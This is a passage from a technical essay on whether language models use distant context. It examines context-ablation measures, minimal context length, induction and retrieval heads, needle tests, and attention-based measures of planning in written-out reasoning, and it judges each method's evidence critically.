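An average over all tokens can hide effects of this kind. Suppose distant text lowers the loss by 3 on one token in a hundred, making that token about twenty times as probable, and has no effect on the others. The average loss falls by 0.03, and a perplexity of 35.2, which the Routing Transformer had on these books, falls only to about 34.2. Someone looking at the overall curve could easily mistake this for a plateau.

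Ablation can also make distant text look more important than it is. O'Connor and Andreas (2021) point out in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?* that language models are very sensitive to input unlike their training text, so a model that can't use distant text might still predict worse after someone scrambles it. They instead measure usable information, which is how much information a predictor with limited computing power can extract from the context. Experimenters can estimate this fairly by training one model on normal text and another on altered text, then testing each on the kind of text it was trained on. This comparison shows what a model of this type could learn to use, which may differ from what a particular trained model does use.

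Redundancy causes the opposite error. If the story mentions the blue pot on the first page and again halfway through, removing either mention may leave the prediction unchanged even if the model used both, because the remaining one is enough. An experimenter who removes only one mention at a time would then conclude that neither matters, so it is worth removing both together as well.

### How much recent text is enough

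Sun and colleagues varied the amount of text and looked at average perplexity. Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Short-Context Dominance*, instead determined for each prediction how much recent text the model needed. They define the minimal context length of a text $s$ with next token $t$ as

$$\mathrm{MCL}(s\mid t)=\min\left\{\ell:\ \mathrm{Top}_1(s_{[-\ell:]})=t\ \text{ and }\ p_{(1)}-p_{(2)}\ge\delta\right\}$$

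Here $s_{[-\ell:]}$ is the last $\ell$ tokens of the text, $\mathrm{Top}_1$ is the token the model considers most likely, $p_{(1)}$ is that token's probability, and $p_{(2)}$ is the second-highest probability. The threshold $\delta$ is 0.2, so the model must give the right token the highest probability, at least 20 percentage points above the second highest.

The following invented numbers show how the definition works at "she knelt and lifted the blue".

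| Tokens the model can read | Most likely | Second | Lead | Enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last 32 | "cloth" 0.30 | "pot" 0.15 | 0.15 | No, wrong token |
| Last 1,056 | "pot" 0.35 | "cloth" 0.25 | 0.10 | No, lead too small |
| Last 2,976 | "pot" 0.80 | "cloth" 0.05 | 0.75 | Yes |

To find the minimal context length, Vakilian and colleagues kept the full text in place, masked everything before a window and lengthened the window step by step. For long documents they started at 32 tokens and added 64 at a time, and for short ones they added 16. If no shorter window works, the minimal context length is 2,976 tokens.

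They used three open models, Llama 3 8B, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B, and six collections of text. News articles, Wikipedia articles and stories from a Reddit writing forum supplied texts of up to 1,000 tokens. US government reports, meeting transcripts and book chapters supplied texts of 6,000 to 7,000 tokens. They tested 10,000 predictions from each collection, at 100 positions in each of 100 documents. They sampled equally from every range of lengths so that neither short nor long texts dominated.

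In the long documents, 75 to 80 percent of predictions needed at most the last 96 tokens, the second window tried. In short documents, the number of predictions that needed a given length of context fell roughly as that length to the power −2 to −2.5, so doubling the length reduced the number by a factor of 4 to 6. In long documents the power was −1.5 to −2, so doubling the length reduced the number by a factor of about 3 to 4. Long documents therefore had more predictions that depended on distant text, but these were still a minority.

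The pattern held for smaller Llama models, for confidence thresholds of 0.05 and 0.1, and for Wikipedia articles in eight languages. Medical, mathematical and programming texts gave similar results, as did reasoning text written by a language model. Whole words, first pieces of split words and later pieces all had similar distributions, so the pattern didn't come from split words, whose endings are easy to guess from their beginnings.

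These figures are evidence against the idea that distant attention usually matters. In Oskin's census, Mistral-7B put over a third of its attention outside the sinks on text more than 64 tokens back, yet only a minority of its confident, correct predictions seem to depend on such text. The comparison is rough because the texts and the versions of the model differ.

### Predictions the measure leaves out

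The 75 to 80 percent figure covers only predictions that the model got right with confidence when it had the full text. Vakilian and colleagues selected these so that the models' failures would not distort the results. But the selection may also have removed many tokens that require distant text the model failed to use.

Suppose the model predicts 500 of 1,000 sampled tokens correctly and confidently, and 390 of those 500 need at most 96 tokens of context. The reported share is 78 percent, but the 390 are only 39 percent of the full sample. We don't know how much context the other 500 need. Some, such as a new character's name, may be unpredictable even with more text, and others may depend on a detail the model overlooked.

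Changes in probability also don't count under this definition once the right token has a sufficient lead. Suppose the model gives "pot" a probability of 0.65 and "vase" 0.35 based on the last 96 tokens, but gives "pot" 0.95 and "vase" 0.05 based on the full text. The minimal context length is at most 96, but the earlier text lowers the loss on "pot" by 0.38, and a program that samples from the model would choose "vase" much less often. Premise 3 is true of this prediction, although the minimal context length is short.

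Vakilian and colleagues therefore added a second measure, which compares whole distributions and doesn't need to know the right token. It is the length of the shortest window whose distribution $p$ comes close enough to the full-text distribution $q$:

$$\sqrt{\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m)}\le\varepsilon,\qquad m=\tfrac12(p+q)$$

The left side is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 if the distributions are identical. For "pot" and "vase" it is 0.28, above both thresholds they used, 0.1 and 0.2. By this measure, the model needs more than 96 tokens of context.

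The two measures gave very different results for Llama 3 8B.

| Text and window | Right token with a sufficient lead | Similar distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Government reports, last 96 tokens | 75% | 36% |
| News articles, last 64 tokens | 81% | 45% |
| Wikipedia, last 64 tokens | 78% | 32% |

For most predictions, text outside the short window changed the distribution noticeably, even though the short window was often enough to identify the next word. The number of predictions that seem to need distant text depends heavily on the threshold. Short windows were still the most common result at 0.2, but at 0.1 the required window lengths were spread more evenly, and many predictions in shorter texts needed nearly the whole input.

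Distant text can change the model's prediction without improving it. It might shift probability from one synonym to another, or make the right word less probable. To show that distant text improves the prediction, a researcher must also check whether it makes the token that actually follows more probable.

### What language requires and what a model uses

Vakilian and colleagues interpret their main result as a property of language, using the models as a stand-in for an ideal predictor. The result only partly supports this interpretation. If a model correctly predicts a word from 96 tokens, those tokens must contain enough information to make that word the best guess. But a better model might still find something useful in the earlier text, even if this one does no better with 7,000 tokens than with 96. The effect of distant text on predictions depends on what the language requires, what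 a model can use, and what it does use in a given case.

In the original story of the hidden key, nothing near the end reveals what is blue, so any predictor needs the opening scene. If the author adds "she remembered the blue pot" twenty tokens before the end, a model no longer needs the scene, though it could still use it and a head might still attend to it. Removing the scene may then hardly change the probability of "pot", in which case the attention map would suggest a dependence that the prediction doesn't have.

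A model can also respond to distant text without using it as fully as it could. Vakilian and colleagues ran models on questions about long passages, once with the full text and once with only the last 32 tokens. If the two next-token distributions differed enough, their method raised the probability of the tokens that the full text had made more likely. On questions about stories, this improved the F1 score, here a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, from 24.0 to 32.0 for Llama 3 8B and from 33.6 to 38.5 for Qwen2-7B. The method did not change the models, so the distant text was already affecting their output, but too weakly to outweigh common continuations of the last few words.

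Ordinary text is therefore a poor guide to what a model can do with distant information, since most of its words can be predicted without any. A test of ability needs questions that a model can't answer from nearby text. Vakilian and colleagues included such a test as a check on their method. They inserted a sentence giving a random six-digit "magic number" into a document, asked for the number at the end, and kept only the cases in which the model answered correctly. The distributions given the full text and given only the last 32 tokens were consistently further apart when the sentence was far back than when it was within those 32 tokens. When the number was far back, distant text clearly changed the prediction, as premise 3 requires.

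### Tasks that depend on earlier text

The 2026 experiments that restricted full-attention layers in hybrid models or removed the farthest-reaching heads in diffusion models also support premise 3 for tasks that require distant text. Masking retrieval heads, which copy information from far back, is a similar test. These tests show that the connection to distant text matters, but a model may still use it unreliably, especially when the input is long.

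Attention weights may not reveal when distant text changes a prediction. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined instructions not to use a certain word, which a model can follow only if the earlier text affects its output. The experimenters measured how much attention went to different parts of the instruction at the point where the model either wrote the forbidden word or avoided it. They looked at the cases where the model was under the most pressure to use the word, which included most of the failures.

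| Part of the instruction | Attention when the model failed | Attention when it succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| "Do not" | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| The forbidden word | 0.011 | 0.012 |

The model's average attention to "Do not" was the same whether or not it obeyed, so nobody could have predicted from that average whether it would follow the instruction. *Semantic Gravity Wells* therefore describes attention weights as a "routing" signal and not a direct indicator of whether the model uses the information. The figures are averages over all heads and layers, so a few heads could behave differently in successes and failures.

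## Heads that copy from far back, and how copying differs from reasoning

Some predictions depend on text thousands of tokens back. According to premise 4, a model that uses such text is reasoning over a long range. Two kinds of attention head are a good test of this premise, because they often read from far back and researchers know a good deal about what they do there, which is mainly copying.

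### How an induction head completes a repeated phrase

An induction head continues a phrase that appeared earlier in the text. If token B followed token A before and A appears again, the head makes B more likely to be predicted next. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) gives the example of a text that repeats "The cat", where these heads promote the continuation "sat on the mat".

The survey *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) describes the mechanism as two heads in different layers working together. Suppose the opening scene of the story about the hidden key includes the words "under the blue pot", and the text near the end reads "she knelt and lifted the blue".

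1. In an early layer, a head at the first "pot" attends one token back, to "blue". It adds to the residual stream at "pot" the information that "blue" came just before.
2. In a later layer, the induction head at the late "blue" computes a query that matches positions whose previous token was "blue". The key at the first "pot" fits.
3. The induction head puts most of its weight on that "pot", about 2,900 tokens back, and copies it. This raises the score of "pot" as the next token.

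The induction head's attention map shows the same pattern that started the argument about myopia, but the head works without any information about keys or hiding places. If the text contained "zorp fleem" and later "zorp" again, the head would predict "fleem" in the same way. How far it looks back depends only on where the first occurrence is.

Language models can depend heavily on induction heads for their predictions. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) gave language models artificial token sequences whose patterns they could learn only from the prompt. When the output of all induction heads was set to zero, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted at chance level, and a model with 3 billion did only somewhat better. Removing the same number of randomly chosen heads had little or no effect.

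In ordinary prose, induction heads also respond to longer repetitions. Oskin measured how much attention Mistral-7B gives to a token that follows an earlier copy of the current words, compared with other tokens at the same distance. The ratio was 1.7 when only the current word matched, 3.8 when the last two matched, and 4.6 when three or more matched. For one head in layer 18, the ratio rose from 21 with one matching word to 176 with two. Still, tokens that follow the previous occurrence of the current word received only 1.7 percent of the attention outside the sinks.

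*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* argues that these heads do more than repeat text literally, and that they play a major part in how large models learn from examples in a prompt. If so, some of them may match patterns more abstract than a repeated word. But a bright spot far back in an attention map could come from either an abstract match or a literal one.

### Retrieval heads and the needle test

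In a needle-in-a-haystack test, the experimenter inserts a sentence, the "needle", into a long unrelated text and asks the model a question that only the needle answers. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, used needles such as a tip to eat a sandwich in San Francisco's Dolores Park on a sunny day. They looked for heads that copy the needle into the answer, and called them retrieval heads.

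A head counts as copying a token if two things are true while the model writes that token. The head's largest attention weight must fall inside the needle, and the token there must be the one the model is writing. The retrieval score for one test is the share of the needle that the head copies:

$$\text{retrieval score}(h)=\frac{|g_h\cap k|}{|k|}$$

Here $k$ is the set of tokens in the needle and $g_h$ is the set that head $h$ copies. If the needle is "eat a sandwich in Dolores Park" and each word is one token, a head that copies four of the six words scores 0.67. Wu and colleagues averaged the score over about 600 tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and needles at ten depths. They called a head a retrieval head if its average score was at least 0.1.

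The score depends on which token gets the most weight, not on how much it gets. A head that puts 0.55 of its weight on an attention sink and 0.45 on the right word scores 0, although it may copy a lot. A head that puts only 0.05 on the right word can score 1 if no other token gets more.

Wu and colleagues tested models from the Llama, Mistral, Yi and Qwen families. They report the share of heads that are retrieval heads as less than 5 percent in their summary and about 3 to 6 percent in their detailed results. Between 45 and 73 percent of heads never copied from the needle. When a model was trained further for longer texts or for conversation, mostly the same heads remained retrieval heads. Retrieval scores correlated above 0.8 between a base model and its descendants, but below 0.1 between models from different families.

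Masking a head removes its contribution to the model, which shows whether the model needs it. When Wu and colleagues masked the 50 heads with the highest scores, about 5 percent of the total, every model scored below 50 out of 100 on the needle test. Masking 50 random heads did much less damage. With only the strongest heads masked, a model might still mention the sandwich but leave out the park. With more masked, it wrote fluent but false answers, such as a visit to the Golden Gate Bridge. Unmasked models also sometimes made up answers, and when they did, the retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token, the usual attention sink.

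In *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, Bayram (2026) repeated the masking test with random five-character codes as needles, so the models could not get the answer by guessing or from their training data.

| Model | Heads masked | Accuracy before | Retrieval heads masked | Random heads masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B | 87 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 58 | 100% | 58% | 100% |

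These results support the first three premises for this kind of task, since the heads take information from the needle and the answer depends on it. But the task requires only copying. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) points out that in needle tests the answer directly follows the words one would search for, which may make the tests too easy. An induction head can therefore reach the answer by continuing a phrase from the question. Wu and colleagues distinguish retrieval heads, which select the information needed to answer the question, from induction heads, which detect repeated patterns, but the same head could do both.

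### Why an average over all heads hides them

*Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 13 of the 1,024 heads in Llama 3.1 8B copy from the needle at a typical step. If each of the 13 put 0.6 of its attention on the right token and the other heads put none there, the average over all heads would be 0.6 × 13 / 1,024, or less than 0.008. On a map of average attention, the attention to that token would be almost invisible next to the sink and the diagonal, even though the answer depends on it.

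Attention weights are more useful for finding relevant text when they come from selected heads. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) ranked passages from long chat histories by how much attention they received while the model read a question. In Llama 3.1 70B, attention from 32 selected heads put 88 percent of the relevant passages in the top ten, compared with 58 percent for an older method that uses all heads. The gap was smaller in the 8B model, at 92 percent compared with 85.

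Oskin found a similar difference on novels. He predicted Mistral-7B's next token by finding the earlier occurrence of the current word that certain heads attended to, then copying whatever followed it. With 16 selected heads, this rule improved a simple text-based predictor by about 1.6 percentage points. With the attention of all 1,024 heads added together, the improvement was only 0.4 to 0.8 points.

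### Retrieval without literal copying

Zhang and colleagues object that Wu and colleagues' score misses heads that find a relevant passage when the model then paraphrases it or draws a conclusion from it. They measure attention while the model reads the question, before it has written anything:

$$\text{QRscore}_h=\frac{1}{|q|}\sum_{i\in q}\ \sum_{j\in D^*}\alpha^{(h)}_{i,j}$$

Here $q$ is the set of question tokens and $D^*$ the set of tokens in the passages that contain the answer. The score is the average share of attention from a question token to the relevant passages. Zhang and colleagues call heads with high scores query-focused retrieval heads, and used 70 realistic questions about long texts to identify them in Llama 3.1 8B.

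Only 8 of the 32 highest-scoring heads were also in the top 32 by Wu and colleagues' measure. Masking the 32 query-focused heads made the model fail the needle test almost completely, while masking the 32 copying heads did much less damage. This is surprising, since the needle test rewards literal copying. A likely explanation is that the model must find the passage while it reads the question, before any head can copy the answer.

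Oskin's experiments on timing support this explanation. He asked Mistral-7B for one of several seven-digit codes hidden in a long text, and blocked attention to the right passage for part of the question. The model answered correctly in 75 of 81 cases when it could attend to the passage from just before the question's key word onward, but in none when it could do so only from just after that word, even though the passage was available during the whole answer. An attention map of the answer tokens alone would not show the step on which the answer depended.

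### Different heads for different tokens and models

Lin and colleagues looked for copying heads separately at each token of the answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, 238 different heads copied from the needle at least once. From one token to the next, the sets of active heads overlapped by only 0.28, on a scale where 1 means the two sets are identical. Wu and colleagues found that the 12 strongest heads of a Llama 2 model were active in every test, but they counted a head as active if it copied at least one token of the needle, so the two results are compatible.

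Masking the heads that were active at each step almost always made the model fail, whereas masking the same number of heads from a fixed list often left the answer intact. Lin and colleagues conclude that a fixed list cannot replace the active heads. The comparison is somewhat unequal, however, because they let the model produce the token before removing the heads that had pointed to it, while the fixed list was made without knowing the token.

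Retrieval also depends on the slowly rotating entries of the rotary position encoding. In the 30 strongest retrieval heads of OLMo-2, Bayram set the 32 slowest of 128 query and key entries to zero. Accuracy on the needle test fell from 100 to 18 percent, while zeroing 32 random entries left it at 98 percent. Zeroing 16 slow entries lowered accuracy to 88.5 percent in OLMo-2 but to 31 percent in Qwen2.5. This smaller cut hardly changed OLMo-2's predictions on plain text but made Qwen2.5's noticeably worse.

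The proportion of retrieval heads varies as well. Bayram used a simpler detection method than Wu and colleagues and found that 4.1 percent of heads in Llama 2 7B and 8.5 percent in OLMo-2 were retrieval heads. A second method, which measured attention from the answer tokens back to the needle, agreed poorly with the first. The two lists of heads overlapped by 47 percent in OLMo-2 and 22 percent in Qwen2.5. The percentage also depends on how many heads a model has. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* found about the same number of retrieval heads in models with fewer, wider heads, so retrieval heads made up a larger share of the total.

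These differences affect how much a model gains from training that targets its retrieval heads. In *From Interpretability to Performance*, Ma and Okazaki (2026) trained models to prefer their normal answers over those they gave with their retrieval heads masked. At 128,000 tokens, this raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on a collection of long-text tasks from 46.4 to 48.7, compared with 47.0 when random heads were masked instead. Qwen3 8B, in which retrieval is less concentrated in a few heads, gained 0.9 points, which was no better than with random masking.

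### Finding a passage by its words or by a description

Needle tests usually repeat a word from the needle in the question, but the NoLiMa test avoids this. In an example from *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025), the text says that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. To answer, a model must connect the opera house with Dresden.

Oskin compared both kinds of question directly. He hid a seven-digit code under a name in a long text, along with three similar codes, and asked for it either by that name or by a description that shared no content words with the passage. The models could attend to the whole text.

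| Model and length | By name, far back | By description, far back | By description, 1,000 tokens back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, 32,000 tokens | 89% | 7% | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 128,000 tokens | 94% | 9% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, 128,000 tokens | 94% | 0% | 99% |

All three models could connect the description with the passage when it was close. When the passage was far back, they found it almost only when it shared a word with the description. The larger model did better at middle distances, scoring 75 percent at 20,000 tokens compared with 17 percent for the 8B model, but it failed completely at 128,000. None of the three is a current frontier model, and the similar codes made the task harder, so newer models may do better.

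When Mistral-7B and Llama 3.1 8B first wrote down the name of the thing described, their accuracy rose from 11 to 69 percent and from 16 to 75 percent, respectively. Both models could evidently connect the description to the name, but they could not use that connection to search distant text until the name was part of the recent text.

However, these heads use more of the content than a search for identical phrases would, at least over the tens or hundreds of tokens that were typical here. In about 80 percent of the cases where Oskin's 16 heads beat a rule that finds the longest matching phrase, the place they copied from shared only the current word with the recent text, not the word before it. The heads often copied from a place in the same scene or one about the same person.

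### A criterion for long-range reasoning

A useful criterion for reasoning is that the output depends on combining distant facts that no single passage supplies together. The answer may still be a word from the text, as long as no single passage is enough to determine which word. Copying a distant word is a less useful criterion, because a text editor's search function would meet it too.

A long story might say that Vera hides a key in a blue pot and, much later, that Tom carries the blue pot to the cellar and a green pot to the attic. "Which pot did Vera hide the key in?" tests copying, because the model can copy "blue" from the first passage. Answering "Which room is the key in?" requires both passages. We can test whether a model combines them by independently changing which pot Vera uses and where Tom takes each pot.

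| Pot with the key | Blue pot's room | Green pot's room | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | Cellar | Attic | Cellar |
| Green | Cellar | Attic | Attic |
| Blue | Attic | Cellar | Attic |
| Green | Attic | Cellar | Cellar |

Knowing only one of the facts leaves both answers equally likely. A model that always copies the blue pot's room gets two of the four versions right, and only a model whose answer depends on both facts can reliably get all four right. Changing the rooms should make no difference on the copying task. This is a form of context ablation in which the experimenter replaces facts instead of removing them.

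In the copying task, a retrieval head's attention map would show a bright spot on the early "blue" in the row where the model predicts "blue". In the two-fact task, the row where the model predicts "cellar" may show only one spot, on "cellar", rather than one on each passage, because the model can combine the facts elsewhere.

*How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* (2025) describes a hypothetical mechanism of this kind, the double induction head. In the story, the model would first add "blue pot" from the nearby words to its representation of "cellar". In the next layer, it would use this to find the earlier passage about the blue pot and copy "key" from there into the same representation. When the model reads "key" in the question, it could then attend directly to "cellar", whose representation now contains a match. This last step looks just like retrieving a single fact. The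 models in that study did not work this way, but the mechanism shows that a single bright spot is as compatible with combining two facts as it is with guessing the room and copying its name. Only the changed versions of the story can distinguish these cases.

A model may also write the intermediate result, as in "The key is in the blue pot, and the blue pot is in the cellar". The map would then show two copying steps in different rows. In Oskin's tests, models with ordinary attention answered more than 90 of 100 questions that required linking two passages. He found no sign that they had linked the passages while reading the document, and concluded that models do the second step as they generate the answer.

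Results on real questions are harder to interpret because models may already know the answers. Lin and colleagues used HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts from the supplied text. Masking the heads that attended to those facts at each step hurt accuracy more than masking fixed or random heads. But Llama 3.1 8B answered 25 percent of the questions exactly right without seeing the text. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) addresses this problem by adding a second needle to NoLiMa that states the missing link. In one version, this link contradicts common knowledge. For example, if the text put the Semper Opera House in Lisbon, a model that relied on its training would name the wrong city. The original NoLiMa question falls between the two tasks because answering it requires combining one distant fact with one from training.

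Even correct attention doesn't guarantee that a model carries out such a chain. In *DYSCO*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3 8B to follow a path through a long list of connections, with exactly one right continuation at each step. As the list grew to 32,000 tokens, accuracy per step fell from over 90 percent to about 20 percent. At most steps, the query-focused heads still ranked the right connection in the top 5 percent, but the attention on it dropped sharply. A map showing only which entries ranked highest would have looked almost equally good whether the model succeeded or failed.

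Conversely, a model can combine distant tokens without attending strongly to any one of them. In the bracket example from Wen and colleagues, no single span shows which bracket must close next, so the prediction meets the criterion even though the attention map is completely flat.

Premise 4 therefore fails as a general rule, but copying can still be a necessary part of reasoning. Wu and colleagues tested Mistral-7B on school mathematics and other questions with its retrieval heads masked. When the model gave only the answer, its accuracy hardly changed, presumably because it relied on what it had learned in training. When it wrote out its reasoning first, its accuracy fell sharply, often because it missed information in the question.

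## Whether looking back marks planning in written-out reasoning

A model that writes out its reasoning often has reason to look back, because each new step may need a number or conclusion from an earlier one. Li and colleagues interpret some of this looking back as a sign of planning. They report a recurring two-part pattern. Attention jumps back at an introductory "preplan" token, and that token or one soon after it is an "anchor" that later parts of the solution keep attending to. They suggest that the model may already have planned the anchor and writes the introductory token first because fluent language needs one. If so, an attention map could show when a model is planning.

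### Two measures of attention in a solution

Li and colleagues studied Qwen3-4B-Base, an open 4-billion-parameter model, on GSM8K, a collection of arithmetic word problems. In one problem, Aaron has 5 more jewels than half of Raymond's 40, and Siobhan has 2 fewer than Aaron. The model's solution includes "So, Aaron has 20 + 5 = 25 jewels." After the model finished a solution, they ran it over the whole text again to record its attention. They sorted the attention heads by how far back each one attends on average, then averaged the attention maps of the local heads and the global heads separately.

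From the local heads they compute the windowed average attention distance (WAAD):

$$\mathrm{WAAD}_i=\sum_{j\le i}\bar\alpha^{\text{loc}}_{i,j}\,\min(i-j,\,W)$$

Here $\bar\alpha^{\text{loc}}_{i,j}$ is the average weight that the local heads at position $i$ give to position $j$, and $W$ is a cap on distance, so any longer distance counts as $W$. Suppose $W$ is 10 and, as the model begins "So, Aaron has", the local heads put 0.5 of their weight on the previous token, 0.3 on a token 6 back and 0.2 on a token 60 back. The measure is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.2 × 10 = 4.3. If at the next position they put 0.9 on the previous token and 0.1 on a token 3 back, it falls to 1.2. Over a whole solution, the values form a sawtooth that peaks where phrases begin.

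Future attention influence (FAI) uses the global heads and averages the attention that a token receives from later ones:

$$\mathrm{FAI}_j=\frac{1}{|N_j|}\sum_{i\in N_j}\bar\alpha^{\text{glob}}_{i,j}$$

$N_j$ is the set of later positions included in the calculation. In the analysis it ran to the end of the solution, while in training it began 10 tokens after $j$. If four later tokens attend to "25" with weights of 0.30, 0.05, 0.25 and 0.20, the influence of "25" is their average, 0.20.

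Despite its name, future attention influence also measures looking back. It measures how much later tokens attend to an earlier one, so researchers can compute it only once the later tokens exist. In the jewel problem, "25" would score high because the next step subtracts 2 from it, whether or not the computation that produced "25" was directed at that step.

### What the distance measure can detect

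Li and colleagues set $W$ to 10 in both the analysis and the main training runs, so every token 10 or more positions back counts as 10 back. If the farthest token in the example were 1,000 back instead of 60, the measure would still be 4.3, but the ordinary mean distance would rise from 14.3 to 202.3.

A peak shows that the local heads moved weight away from the closest tokens, but the weight may have gone to an earlier step of the solution or only to the beginning of the same sentence. The measure therefore can't show long-range retrieval, especially as it comes from the heads that look back least. Li and colleagues say they chose the window because they were mainly interested in local dependencies. They also limited many training runs to 1,024 tokens, partly because long-range dependencies could dilute the effect of their method.

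Attention sinks may also contribute to the peaks, since a weight of 0.4 on a sink at the start of the text would add 4 to the measure. Whether they did depends on how Li and colleagues isolated the attention patterns of the response tokens. If they left out all attention to the prompt, they removed the usual sink, but they also removed attention to the question, where the numbers come from. If they kept attention to the prompt, the sink could raise the peaks and also make inactive heads look global when they sorted the heads by mean distance.

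The global heads may have their own attention sinks within the solution. Li and colleagues found that commas, periods and line breaks consistently attracted extra attention across many layers and heads. They suspect that the model gathers information at these boundaries. That is possible, but earlier research found sinks on the same kinds of tokens.

### How regular the rhythm is

Li and colleagues tested the pattern by comparing the distance peaks with the model's uncertainty, measured as the entropy of its next-token probabilities. They also counted how many influence peaks fell on or directly after a distance peak, and they estimated the chance level by shuffling the positions of the peaks.

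| Model and task | Uncertainty, all tokens | Uncertainty, distance peaks | Influence peaks at or after a distance peak, chance | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, math | 0.24 | 0.36 | 37% | 53% |
| Qwen3-4B, general questions | 0.53 | 0.71 | 37% | 49% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, math | 0.24 | 0.31 | 30% | 40% |

The pattern appears in both models, but it has many exceptions. Even in the first row, 47 percent of the influence peaks did not follow a distance peak.

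Shuffling also ignores grammar, which makes the comparison fairly easy to pass. In "So, Aaron has 20 + 5 = 25 jewels", the phrase opens with a connecting word, followed by the name and numbers that later steps use. Many English sentences have this order, so influence peaks would tend to follow phrase openings even if the model did no planning. A stricter baseline would move the peaks only between tokens at similar positions in a phrase.

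The link with uncertainty also has a simple explanation, which Li and colleagues themselves give. After "by the", the model can easily predict "way" from the last two tokens. At the start of a new step, the recent words don't determine what comes next, so the model looks farther back for information that could. This would help even a model that computes only what it needs to predict the next token.

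### Replacing influential tokens

In the study's most direct test, Li and colleagues took 70 problems, replaced either a token with high future attention influence or one with low influence, and let the model continue. They compared each continuation with the original by Jaccard similarity, the number of content words shared by both texts divided by the number in either. Similarity averaged 0.534 after replacing high-influence tokens and 0.631 after replacing low-influence ones. It was lower for the high-influence tokens in 87.14 percent of trials, or 61 of 70.

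In one problem, Terry eats 2 yogurts a day, and 4 yogurts cost $5. The question is how much he spends in 30 days. The model's original solution begins "To determine how much Terry spends on yogurt over 30 days".

| Original token | Replacement | Influence | Similarity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| much | many | High | 0.383 | Different method, right answer |
| much | long | High | 0.255 | Answers a different question |
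| spends | will | Low | 0.946 | Same method, right answer |
| over | in | Low | 1.000 | Same method, right answer |

All three tokens are near the start, so position doesn't explain the contrast here. But the replacements change the meaning by different amounts. "In 30 days" means almost the same as "over 30 days", while "how long" makes the question about a length of time. The text after "how long" would probably differ whatever the attention map looked like.

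A fair comparison over all 70 problems would match the two groups for position and for the model's uncertainty. An earlier change leaves more text that can differ. Substituting the model's second choice may open another reasonable method if the model was undecided, but it may introduce an error that the model then has to work around if it was nearly certain of its first choice. The reported comparison describes the groups only by their rank on future attention influence, so differences in position and uncertainty may account for part of the gap.

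The result still gives some support to the idea that tokens with high future attention influence affect the text that follows them. But the experiment selected tokens by how much attention they received later, not by how far back the model looked when it wrote them. It therefore tests the claim about anchor tokens but not the claim about preplan tokens.

### What better training shows about the interpretation

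Li and colleagues also used their measures in reinforcement learning, where a model writes solutions, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the tokens of successful solutions more probable. Their baseline, GRPO, gives every token in a solution the same credit. They multiplied the credit by 1.5 at selected tokens, normally the top 40 percent by one of the measures. A combined version also moved some of an anchor's extra credit to the preplan token before it.

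The table shows percent accuracy on Countdown, on ZebraLogic's logic puzzles, and averaged over five math tests. In Countdown, the model must combine four numbers to reach a target. The math results are for a model with 8 billion parameters, and the others are for models with 4 billion.

| Tokens with extra credit | Countdown | ZebraLogic | Math tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 83.9 | 39.4 |
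| Random | 55.0 | 89.3 | 39.6 |
| High uncertainty | 57.7 | 90.3 | 40.1 |
| Sharp change in attention distance | 59.9 | 91.4 | 41.3 |
| High future attention influence | 60.4 | 93.2 | 42.1 |
| Distance and influence combined | 63.1 | 93.5 | 43.2 |

Attention evidently helps identify useful tokens, since the last three methods beat the others on every task. But giving extra credit to random tokens produced more than half of the total gain on ZebraLogic, and choosing uncertain tokens produced almost half of the total gain on Countdown. A method can therefore beat the baseline without any information about planning.

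The rule for choosing preplan tokens is also broader than the name suggests, because it ranks tokens by the absolute change in attention distance from one token to the next. If the distance is 1.3 at a period, 4.3 at the following "So" and 1.2 at the comma after it, the changes are 3.0 at the period and 3.1 at "So". The end of the old step therefore ranks almost as high as the beginning of the new one.

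Two further experiments make it doubtful that the gains come from detecting long-range planning. With extra credit based on distance alone, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 38.6 percent on the math tests with a window of 10 tokens and 37.0 percent with a window of 20, compared with 37.1 percent for the baseline. If looking far back explained the gain, the 20-token window should not have removed it, since it captures more of the distance. Differences of a point or two may be partly noise, but they do not favor the long-range interpretation.

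The other experiment compared layers. Influence peaks followed distance peaks least often in the middle third of the model, at 26 percent above chance, compared with 60 percent in the top third and 37 percent in the bottom third. Yet attention from the middle layers was the most useful training signal for the combined method, which averaged 39.2 percent with it. The method averaged 36.4 percent with attention from the top layers and 36.6 percent with attention from the bottom layers, both slightly below the baseline.

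Giving more credit to words that separate good solutions from bad ones can improve training, and such words may well come at the start of a step, even if the model hasn't worked out the rest of the step when it writes them. Li and colleagues call attention a "mechanistic blueprint of reasoning itself" in one version of their abstract and "a natural substrate for interpreting LLM reasoning" in the version listed by the machine-learning conference ICML. In their discussion, they describe the rhythm as a regularity useful for assigning credit and say it is not a complete theory of how models reason.

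### Receiver heads and thought anchors

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, studied longer solutions sentence by sentence. They call sentences with an outsized effect on the rest of the reasoning "thought anchors". Their main model was R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which writes long reasoning before it answers. They chose ten difficult math problems that it solved 25 to 75 percent of the time, and used one correct and one incorrect solution for each. The solutions averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens, so the study could detect long-distance attention that a 10-token window would miss.

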